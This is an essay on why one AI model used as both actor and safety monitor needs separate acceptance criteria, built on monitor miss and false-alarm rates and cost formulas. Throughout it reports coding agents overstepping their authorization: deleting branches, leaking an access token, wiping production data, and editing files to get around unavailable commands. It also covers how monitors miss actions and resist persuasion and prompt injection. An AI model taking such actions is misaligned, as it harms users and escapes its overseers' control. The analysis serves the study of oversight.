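# Why the same AI model needs different acceptance criteria as monitor and as actor

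## Actors, monitors and acceptance criteria

A company can use the same AI model both as an actor, which runs commands, sends messages or changes files, and as a monitor, which judges whether an AI agent's actions are safe. Before the model takes on either job, somebody has to decide how well it must do on a test. A result that is good enough for one job may be too weak for the other, or irrelevant to it.

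A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and most projects keep some branches on the developer's own machine and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern that matched the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The case comes from an internal incident log that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a second model now reads the user's request and the proposed command before the command runs. It would block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

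The second model can be a copy of the first. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the monitor runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so when a developer's agent also runs on Sonnet 5, the same model is both actor and monitor. If the agent runs on the older Sonnet 4.6, the monitor does too.

The copy that proposed the deletion is the *actor*, a model whose outputs take effect in the world. The copy that ruled on it is the *monitor*, a model that judges an actor's actions and can flag or block them. One model can fill either role. An *acceptance criterion* is the test result a model must reach before anyone may use it in a given role. The criterion for an actor might be that it attempts an unauthorized deletion in fewer than one session in a thousand. The criterion for a monitor might be that it catches at least 90% of dangerous commands and blocks no more than 1% of harmless ones.

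Using the same model as both actor and monitor was common by late 2026. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Of those surveyed, 47% said their employers depend on coding agents to check the agents' own code, and only 14% said their employers had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and the reported wording doesn't establish how often the writing and reviewing agents run on the same weights.

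In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the code generator and the code reviewer are "the same underlying model with different tasks" (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025). In October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) a day from outside the company. Anthropic made its command checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps.

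### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A monitor can let a dangerous action through, which is a *miss* (false negative), or it can flag or block a harmless one, which is a *false alarm* (false positive). *Recall* is the share of dangerous actions the monitor catches, so it equals one minus the miss rate. To convert these rates into numbers of actions, one also needs the *base rate*, the share of the actor's actions that are dangerous.

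Anthropic published error rates for its monitor at two settings. A fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, answers yes or no without reasoning. Whatever it flags goes to a second pass, which reasons before it answers. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second pass, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The table applies those rates to a hypothetical run of 10,000 actions, 100 of which are dangerous.

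| | Fast filter alone | Filter plus second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked (false alarms) | 842 | 40 |
| Harmless actions allowed | 9,058 | 9,860 |

The right column lets through ten more dangerous actions than the left but needlessly blocks the actor about 800 fewer times. The miss rates are rough because Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to measure them on. Which column is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the table doesn't measure.

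In many monitors, this choice is made by setting one number, the *decision threshold*. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of AI agents, includes a monitor that scores the suspiciousness of every message and tool call from 0 to 1. The framework blocks any action whose score reaches the threshold, which is 0.5 by default. If a user lowers the threshold to 0.2, the monitor also blocks everything that scores between 0.2 and 0.5. Dangerous actions in that range are no longer missed, but harmless ones become false alarms, even though the model and its scores have not changed. Because the framework logs every score, an evaluator can calculate the miss and false-alarm rates for any other threshold without running the monitor again.

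*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a monitor as a decision rule, a calibrated threshold that turns a stream of safety signals into a verdict of safe or unsafe. By that definition, the same model at two thresholds is two monitors, so a criterion is incomplete unless it names both the model and the threshold. Anthropic's two settings differ by more than a threshold, since the second pass also reasons. Reasoning can help a model tell harmless actions from dangerous ones, whereas changing the threshold only moves the line between them, so the table probably shows a better trade-off than changing the threshold alone would give.

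When an actor takes fewer dangerous actions, a smaller share of the monitor's blocks are correct, even if the monitor's error rates stay the same. At the error rates in the right-hand column, if only 10 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous, the monitor catches about 8 of them and still raises about 40 false alarms. Its recall is still 83%, but the share of its blocks that stop a dangerous action drops from two thirds to one sixth.

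Base rates are hard to estimate from deployment data. OpenAI's second monitor for Codex, Auto-review, approves or denies actions that would leave the agent's sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks its commands can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which denied 7. Those 7 may include false alarms, and they exclude anything the monitor missed, so the denial rate of 7 in 10,000 is only a rough indication of the base rate.

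In the same snapshot, the monitor never received the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. If one of them was dangerous, the overall system let it through, but it would not count as a miss when the monitor is tested on the requests it does receive. Anyone reporting the monitor's recall therefore has to state which actions the figure covers.

### Advising or blocking, before or after

Monitors also differ in what their verdicts can do, and Auto-review's verdicts can block an action. When the main agent asks to run something outside the sandbox, the request goes to a reviewer, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as "itself a Codex agent with a narrower job". The action runs only if the reviewer approves it. After a denial, the main agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction to find a materially safer way or to stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last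 50 reviews, end the agent's turn.

The Codex code reviewer *advises*. It leaves comments on a pull request, and whoever wrote the change decides how to respond. Trębacz and colleagues report that code authors inside OpenAI responded to 52.7% of comments by changing the code. Advice has an effect only if people take it seriously, and they bypass a noisy tool, so the team accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms.

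Both of Codex's monitors work before a command is run or a change is merged into the shared code, but other monitors work afterwards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies have monitors read transcripts of what their internal agents have already done. The monitors pass suspicious activity to human reviewers, who judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. Such a monitor cannot prevent the action it reviews, but it can reveal it in time to limit the damage or stop the next one. Its usefulness therefore depends partly on speed, and GovAI recommends that companies report the time between an attack and its detection.

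A monitor that checks an action beforehand can often block it, but not always. The code reviewer checks code before the merge but cannot prevent the merge. In Claude Code, the same monitor can block at one point and only warn at another. When the main agent hands part of its task to a helper agent, the monitor can refuse the handover. When the helper finishes, the monitor reads everything the helper did and can only attach a warning to the results. An error rate from the first check would be a poor guide to the second, because the second covers a whole history and most of the consequences have already happened.

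### One set of weights, two evaluations

A model's weights are the numbers, fixed during training, that determine how it responds to a given input. A model used as both actor and monitor has the same weights in both roles, but one evaluation is still not enough to cover both.

The criteria differ partly because a test measures more than the model's weights. The actor receives a task and can respond with any command. The monitor in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs, and must decide whether the action may run. In their account of Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues explain that they separate the roles because the main agent is optimized to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether to approve.

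The two tests also measure different things. Testing the actor measures how often it attempts something dangerous, which is the base rate. Testing the monitor measures its recall and false-alarm rate. Neither result can replace the other. A model that attempts one dangerous action in 10,000 could catch nearly all of another agent's dangerous actions, or fewer than half.

Even two checking jobs can need different acceptance criteria. When OpenAI uses automated checks to grade a model's code during training, it wants to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms. For a reviewer whose comments people read, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every mistake. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single verifier for both settings risks failing in both.

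The same model can still serve as both actor and monitor. The practitioners' guide *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025) calls this usually fine because judging is a different task. It recommends testing the model separately as a judge, even if it has already been tested on the main task. The test compares its judgments with human labels on held-out examples and measures the share of actual positives it catches and the share of actual negatives it passes.

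If each role needs a criterion, it remains to say how the two should compare, and here people give three different answers.

Some would set a lower standard for monitors than for actors. Anthropic says that its classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable" and that the starting point is to make autonomous work substantially safer than it would be with no guardrails. The reasoning is that a monitor that can only block actions does not delete any branches itself, and if it misses a deletion, the user is no worse off than without it. This assumes that the alternative is no safeguard at all, and that nobody gives the actor more freedom or watches it less closely because the monitor is there. Anthropic limits its claim by not offering the classifier as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

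Engineers of safety-critical machines have traditionally taken the opposite approach. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, discuss a common design for self-driving vehicles in which a component called the Doer plans the driving and a simpler one called the Checker stops any unsafe command. The design is attractive because only the Checker has to meet the demanding standard for safety-critical parts, while the Doer can meet a lower one. Applied to AI agents, this would set a higher bar for the monitor than for the actor. It assumes that safety rests on the monitor, that the monitor covers every kind of danger that matters, and that the actor cannot overrule it. Koopman and colleagues propose testing that assumption by asking whether a malicious Doer with complete knowledge of the design could compromise safety. If it could, the Doer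 is also safety-relevant and the lower standard is not enough for it.

The remaining option is to use the same acceptance criteria for both roles. This is simpler, since the same weights presumably hold the same knowledge of what is dangerous, and a developer would need to run only one set of tests. But it assumes that this knowledge influences the model's choices as an actor as much as its judgments as a monitor. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a measurement problem. A model may recognize an action as unsafe when asked whether it is safe, but that recognition may have much less effect on the action it chooses when asked what to do next.

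## What a mistake costs in each role

The argument for holding monitors to a lower standard starts with the fact that an actor's mistake takes effect as soon as the action runs. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and another that tried to restructure a live database. Some losses are much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season of television.

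A monitor's miss does harm only if the actor has already made a mistake, so even a monitor that approves everything does no damage when the actor proposes nothing dangerous. *ScopeJudge* (2026) tests monitors for agents that look for security holes in computer systems. A miss there lets the agent act outside its permitted scope, whereas a false alarm "merely escalates a legitimate call to a human", although enough false alarms may wear out the person approving the calls.

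A false alarm usually causes a delay or a retry, or takes up somebody's time. Anthropic says that in Claude Code it leads to "a single retry", because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent found a safer path after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says that its monitor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Engineers of protection systems make the same distinction between failures of omission and failures of commission, in which a system activates when it isn't needed (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*).

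If all this holds, a monitor can be wrong fairly often and still be worth having. The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm false alarms and missed dangers each cause, and on how rare danger is.

### The expected benefit per action

Let p be the base rate, r the monitor's recall and f its false-alarm rate. H is the average harm from a dangerous action, C is the cost of a false alarm, and K is the cost of running the monitor on one action.

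With no monitor, the expected loss per action is p·H. The monitor prevents a fraction r of that loss. It also flags harmless actions, which make up 1−p of the total, at the rate f and at a cost of C each. Its expected benefit per action is therefore

**p·r·H − (1−p)·f·C − K**

If K is small enough to ignore, the benefit is positive when

**r/f > ((1−p)/p) · (C/H)**

The left side describes the monitor and the right side describes the job, so the same monitor can pass in one job and fail in another.

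*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a radiotherapy paper, traces this idea to the philosopher C. S. Peirce. Peirce assigned a profit to each correct alarm and a loss to each false one, then divided the net total by the number of cases. With H as the profit and C as the loss, his formula gives the first two terms above.

Suppose 100 out of one million actions are dangerous. Each dangerous action does $10,000 of damage, and each false alarm costs $10, about five minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. Both the damage and false-alarm costs are invented. Anthropic measured the error rates used here. The full monitor had a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, while its fast filter alone had a 6.6% miss rate and an 8.5% false-alarm rate.

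| Dollars per million actions | No monitor | Fast filter alone | Filter plus second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous: harm from actions let through | 1,000,000 | 66,000 | 170,000 |
| 100 dangerous: cost of false alarms | 0 | 850,000 | 40,000 |
| 100 dangerous: total loss | 1,000,000 | 916,000 | 210,000 |
| 1 dangerous: total loss | 10,000 | 851,000 | 42,000 |

With 100 dangerous actions, the full monitor cuts the loss from $1,000,000 to about $210,000, so it is worth running at any K below 79 cents per action. Its ratio r/f is about 208, far above the break-even ratio of about 10. The fast filter catches more of the dangerous actions, but its ratio is 11, barely above break-even.

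That ranking depends on how much each kind of error costs. The filter alone catches about ten more dangerous actions and raises about 81,000 more false alarms, so it becomes the better choice once missing a dangerous action costs more than about 78,000 dollars. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on the economics of deliberately limited systems, treats the threshold as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". By its standard, a system is badly built if its operators can't move the threshold when the stakes change.

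The full monitor raises about 4,083 flags, and only 83 of them, about 2%, are correct. Blocking the flagged actions is still worthwhile. Blocking an action that has probability q of being dangerous saves q·H and loses (1−q)·C on average, so a block is worthwhile whenever q exceeds C/(H+C), which is about 0.1% for the values of H and C used here.

Doctors use the same relation in reverse when they can't measure the harms. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which means he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A company could likewise ask how likely danger must be to justify stopping its agent. If the answer is 2%, it is treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and the monitor in the example roughly breaks even.

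If only one of the million actions is dangerous, the same monitor prevents 8,300 dollars of expected harm, but its false alarms cost 40,000 dollars. The monitor breaks even at about five dangerous actions per million. Above roughly 5,800 per million, even the actions it approves are risky enough that blocking everything would be cheaper, and the sensible response is to stop running the actor.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, found limits like these for software that watches a network for break-ins. They assumed that ignoring an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. For one detector, the best policy was to ignore every alarm if fewer than about one session in 15 million was an intrusion, and to treat every session as an intrusion if more than 0.71% were. A simulated day on an Air Force network had 43 intrusion attempts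 in 660,000 sessions, or about one in 15,000, which is well within these limits.

The base rate of dangerous actions by coding agents is less clear. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. No real conversation triggered the highest level. The moderate-severity alerts amount to at most about 100 per million conversations, and one conversation can contain many actions. This count excludes whatever the monitor missed, and it would be higher with a lower bar for "dangerous". Still, a base rate below five per million actions is quite plausible for the most serious misbehavior.

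### Two meanings of "17% wrong"

An actor that is wrong 17% of the time takes 170,000 harmful actions in a million, which cost 1.7 billion dollars at 10,000 dollars each. A monitor's 17% miss rate applies only to the dangerous actions the actor attempts, so if the actor attempts 100 of them, the monitor lets 17 through.

To reduce harm by the same amount without a monitor, a developer would have to improve the actor until it took 17 dangerous actions per million instead of 100. So the same 17 harmful actions can appear as a 17% error rate in a monitor's test report and a 0.0017% error rate in an actor's.

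Computing the monitor's errors as a share of all its decisions doesn't make the figures comparable, because by that measure the monitor in the example does worse than one that approves everything. The example monitor has 17 misses and about 4,000 false alarms, so it is wrong on 0.4% of actions. A monitor that approved everything would prevent nothing, but it would be wrong on only 100 actions, or 0.01%.

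### Harm that an average hides

The formula multiplies recall by the average harm, which works only if the monitor catches expensive mistakes about as reliably as cheap ones. Suppose one of the 100 dangerous actions permanently destroys data and accounts for half of the million dollars of harm. If the monitor misses that action and catches 83 of the others, it still has 83% recall, but it prevents about $419,000 of harm instead of $830,000. Reversibility changes H. Deleting a branch that a colleague can restore in a minute may cost no more than a false alarm, while deleting the only copy of a finished television season costs the full value of the season.

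If a single miss would bankrupt the company, its owners will care less about the expected saving than about the chance of any miss at all. With 100 dangerous attempts and a 17% miss rate, at least one miss is practically certain. To keep that chance below 1%, the monitor could miss no more than about one dangerous action in 10,000, assuming its misses are independent. A monitor that saves 79% of the expected loss can therefore still be far too unreliable.

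*Removable Defects* reaches a similar general requirement that the tolerable miss rate for fatal harms must shrink in proportion as their severity grows. The effort needed for detection grows only with the logarithm of the severity, so each tenfold cut in the miss rate adds the same fixed amount of effort. But that result comes from hypothesis testing, where a tester can keep collecting evidence, and a monitor reading one proposed command may have no more to collect. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Running the monitor again on the same transcript would probably repeat many of those mistakes.

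### When a false alarm is the worse error

Even when each miss costs a thousand times as much as each false alarm, false alarms can do more total damage if dangerous actions are rare enough. This happens whenever (1−p)·f·C exceeds p·(1−r)·H, where p is the share of actions that are dangerous, f is the false-alarm rate, C is the cost of a false alarm, r is the share of dangerous actions caught, and H is the cost of a miss. If 100 of a million actions are dangerous, misses cost 170,000 dollars and false alarms cost 40,000. If only one is dangerous, the expected cost of misses falls to 1,700 dollars, while false alarms still cost 40,000.

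A single false alarm can also be very disruptive, depending on what it triggers. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests detectors for agents about to leak information, notes that if a flag stops the whole agent, the relevant measure is whether a run contains at least one flag. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps and 64% over twenty. At Anthropic's 0.4% rate, about a third of harmless 100-action sessions would contain a false alarm.

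Anthropic avoids most of this disruption by letting the agent continue after a block. But after three denials in a row or twenty in total in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user, or terminates the agent if it is running unattended. At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a run of about 5,000 harmless actions would produce twenty false alarms on average. Three in a row would be very unlikely if false alarms were independent, but an agent that retries the same legitimate step may well be blocked for the same reason each time.

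The effect of a block also depends on when it happens. If a monitor stops an agent that has replaced a leaked password on twenty of forty servers, the leaked password still works on the other twenty, and the two groups may no longer be able to connect to each other. In this case C could be as large as H. A block is then worthwhile only if the action is more likely than not to be dangerous, but only 2% of the flagged actions in the million-action example are dangerous.

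Experimental evidence suggests that interrupting an agent partway through a task can do more damage than it prevents. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to predict when an agent would fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The predictor was accurate, with an AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random failing case above a random successful one) of 0.94. Yet on a set of research questions, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate (MiniMax-M2.1) from 64% to 38%. Another agent, GLM-4.7, stayed at 70% in its best condition.

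Vasudev and colleagues explain this with a version of the expected-benefit formula that counts a rescued task and a ruined one equally. Interventions help only if the agent's failure rate exceeds d/(r+d), where r is now the share of failing tasks that interventions rescue and d is the share of succeeding tasks that they ruin. In a pilot with simulated household chores, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so interrupting the agent would help only if it failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and interventions did help slightly.

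These were ordinary task failures, so an intervention could save at most one task, whereas blocking a dangerous deletion can save far more. In both settings, a false alarm may do much more harm than a retry, and the amount of harm depends heavily on the agent receiving it. A high AUROC is also weak evidence of a low error rate at the threshold in use. One of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 test cases in which an agent carried out a planted instruction.

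*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from calculating when it is worth stopping a simulated robot arm and restarting its task. Even with an ideal detector, which spots every failure immediately, needless restarts would outweigh the savings once the false-alarm rate passed 2.0–3.3%. The real monitors passed on standard detection and timing metrics in 61 of 75 verdicts, but when restarts were weighed against savings, none of the 15 comparisons favored a monitor over never intervening. H was small in this experiment because every failure ran until time was up, so stopping early saved only time. If failing robots also broke things, a monitor could raise more false alarms and still be worth using.

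An alarm can also fail because nobody reads it. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a small computer network with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand produces about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of alarms are right, and Axelsson writes that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm even if only half its warnings were false.

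The monitor in the million-action example saved 790,000 dollars at that same 2%. A flag that goes straight back to the agent needs no human reader. But if people had to check all 4,083 flags at five minutes each, they would spend about 340 hours, or four hours per dangerous action found. If they started approving flagged actions without checking them, the monitor's effective recall would fall toward zero, and the delays would remain.

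Users may also respond to false alarms by turning the monitor off. Trębacz and colleagues found that frequent approval requests push Codex users toward full access, where the sandbox blocks nothing, and that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". If one false alarm in a hundred makes a user switch the monitor off for the next 10,000 actions, that user loses 7,900 dollars of protection at the example's saving of 79 cents per action. This adds an average of 79 dollars to the apparent 10-dollar cost of each false alarm.

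## Judging a monitor against having no safeguard

The effect of switching off a monitor depends on what replaces it. If nothing does, every dangerous action it would have caught goes through. If the user starts reading each command carefully instead, fewer dangerous actions may get through than before. The *comparator* is whatever would be in place without the monitor, which could be a careful reviewer, a hurried user or nothing at all. A monitor's *marginal benefit* is the harm it prevents relative to that comparator, minus the drawbacks it adds.

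The argument for accepting an imperfect monitor rests on its marginal benefit. If the agent will run anyway, it will attempt some dangerous actions. A monitor that catches more of them than the alternative would, without excessive drawbacks, leaves the user better off whatever its miss rate. The formula for expected benefit assumes that the alternative is no safeguard. If the alternative is another safeguard, only the monitor's extra recall counts as a benefit. The argument also assumes that adding the monitor changes nothing else.

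Anthropic has compared auto mode, its name for running Claude Code under a monitor, with several of these alternatives, and the verdict depends on the alternative.

### How auto mode works

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. By March 2026, users were accepting 93% of these prompts. They could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, which needs new settings for each new capability. They could also use the "dangerously-skip-permissions" flag, which turns the prompts off without replacing them with another safeguard. Anthropic built auto mode as a middle option. It was released first to Team-plan users as a research preview, and The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that Anthropic still recommended running the agent in a sandbox.

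In Claude Code's auto mode, many actions never reach the monitor. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project, because developers can review those edits through version control, which records every change. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine all go to the monitor. Some users have standing rules that approve, for example, every Python command. Auto mode suspends these rules because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.

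Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the monitor so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to approve an action, and withholds tool outputs so that hostile text on a web page can't reach the monitor. A separate probe scans those outputs and warns the agent if they seem to contain planted instructions. Without the explanations and outputs, the monitor can't tell whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" looked up the ID or invented it. But when Anthropic added them, the monitor did worse on overeager actions, in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. A version that saw only the actions, not the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. By August, Anthropic had given the monitor selected facts, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code was going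 to a public repository.

The monitor's fast filter and slower second pass get the same input and rules, and only the final instruction differs. The monitor has more than twenty rules for what to block, including mass deletion, leaking data, disabling logs and pushing changes past a review. It treats an action as unauthorized unless the user has permitted it, so asking "can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission to fix it.

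### What the March 2026 results leave open

The full monitor's 0.4% false-alarm rate was measured on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and its 17% miss rate was measured on 52 real overeager actions. In a third test, on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised, it missed 5.7%. Leaks were probably easier to catch because sending passwords to an unknown website looks wrong whatever the user asked for, whereas a deletion is overeager only if it goes beyond what the user meant.

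The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a model to notice, the true miss rate is higher than the measured one.

Anthropic wrote that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". It considered auto mode a substantial improvement for somebody who skips permissions, but "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully. In March that was a judgment, because Anthropic had published a miss rate for the monitor but not for people.

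### Auto mode against an ordinary user

In August 2026 Anthropic published data on how often people refuse dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode, the monitor, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat.

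The monitor blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and the tester refused 6 that the monitor allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have caught 943 between them.

The table compares four options for a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous and do 10,000 dollars of damage each, as in the earlier example. The monitor has the March error rates, and each false alarm costs 10 dollars. The hurried user catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers did. The other figures are invented. The hurried user spends 2 seconds on each action, while the careful reviewer spends 30 seconds and catches 95% of dangerous actions. Both people's time costs 120 dollars an hour.

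| Safeguard | Dangerous actions let through | Damage ($) | Cost of checking ($) | Total ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Hurried user | 86 | 864,000 | 67,000 | 931,000 |
| Monitor | 17 | 170,000 | 40,000 | 210,000 |
| Careful reviewer | 5 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 |

Using the monitor leads to less damage than relying on the hurried user, and it costs less. The monitor lets through 12 more dangerous actions than the careful reviewer, but it saves enough time to be the better choice here. Careful review becomes the better choice once the average dangerous action does more than $80,000 of damage. This fits Anthropic's advice, repeated in August, that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

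The tester study has several limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no projects or data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The planted commands were obvious, so the monitor's 89% is weak evidence of how it handles ambiguous cases. Anthropic also paid for the study and had a product to launch.

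The study's most important limit is that it measured a typical user, so a careful reviewer can't use it to decide whether to switch. But careful reviewers of permission prompts may be rare. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often. The sample came from social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

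For many Claude Code users, the alternative to a monitor is almost no safeguard. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. About 48% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved either every shell command or every command to an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. People who still saw prompts approved 97% of them. Most prompts are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, but the same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans.

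### Flagged sessions and the new default

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, there was an unrequested action at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database.

Users chose their own mode, so manual and auto mode sessions may differ in more than the safeguard. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who runs three or four sessions in auto mode but reviews each action himself when the work affects other teams. If many people do this, manual sessions would contain riskier work and have a higher harm rate even if both safeguards worked equally well. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions,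 so they depend on what the safety systems flag in each mode.

Nuro also leaves research agents running in auto mode after its engineers have finished for the day. If the company would not run those agents without a monitor, the alternative is to leave them switched off, where they do no damage. Compared with that, every harmful action the monitor misses adds harm, though the agents' work may well be worth the risk.

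A monitored agent can get a perfect score while the monitor contributes almost nothing. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test agents against web pages and files containing hidden instructions. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, but with the checks off, an average of just 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. In Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Auto-review, compared with 19.03% without it. Claude Code had the lower attack success rate, but Auto-review stopped about 13 in every 100 attacks, while auto mode stopped about 1 in 1,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster that year, wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation of the Claude result.

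Based on these comparisons, Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, except for users who had set their own default. Terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan from release 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

A default applies to both hurried and careful users, so the baseline for judging it is a mix of the two. With the catch rates in the table, moving everyone to the monitor lets through fewer dangerous actions in total unless more than about 85% of users were careful reviewers. A careful reviewer who accepts the new default without thinking about it is still less protected than before.

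### Harder tests against no safeguard

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 ambiguous requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services and remove stored files. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and 115 of them (81%) went through.

Of those 115, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't check. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects, which had much the same effect. The monitor received the other 91 unsafe actions and missed 64 of them, or 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it received.

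Ji and colleagues warn against comparing either figure directly with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues wrote deliberately vague requests and placed forbidden targets right beside permitted ones, such as two jobs whose names differ by a letter. The 81% also counts actions that the monitor never received, so it measures the protection a user would get from the whole system on this kind of task. Anthropic's 17% measures the monitor's judgment on a different kind of task.

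The same agent, run with no permission checks, completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely, against 42 in auto mode. With the monitor, safe completions rose from 14 to 19 on restarting services and fell from 7 to 6 on removing stored files. The monitor missed four fifths of the unsafe actions, but it may still have been slightly better than no safeguard. Each request was run only once, so a difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

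In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison on 682 tasks in which carrying out a legitimate request carelessly causes harm. Without approval, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. With auto mode, 14.8% did, but safe completions fell from 57.4% to 44.0%. That is about 33 fewer harmful outcomes and 91 fewer safe completions. If the monitor caused the whole drop in safe completions, it would be worth using only where a harmful outcome is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a finished task is good.

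Auto mode's monitor probably didn't cause the whole difference in safe completions. The agent without approval ran in a different program from Claude Code, and the program affects how an agent works. When the researchers kept Claude Code but replaced its monitor with their own, Caper, safe completions were still only 45.5%. They also ran auto mode's monitor on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the version Anthropic ships may perform differently.

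Caper runs each command in an isolated environment, shows a model what the command did, and undoes the changes if the model flags them. In Claude Code, the share of harmful outcomes was 10.0% with Caper, compared with 14.8% with auto mode. Both do better than no safeguard, so a company that can choose between them should compare them with each other.

### Whether a monitor can make things worse

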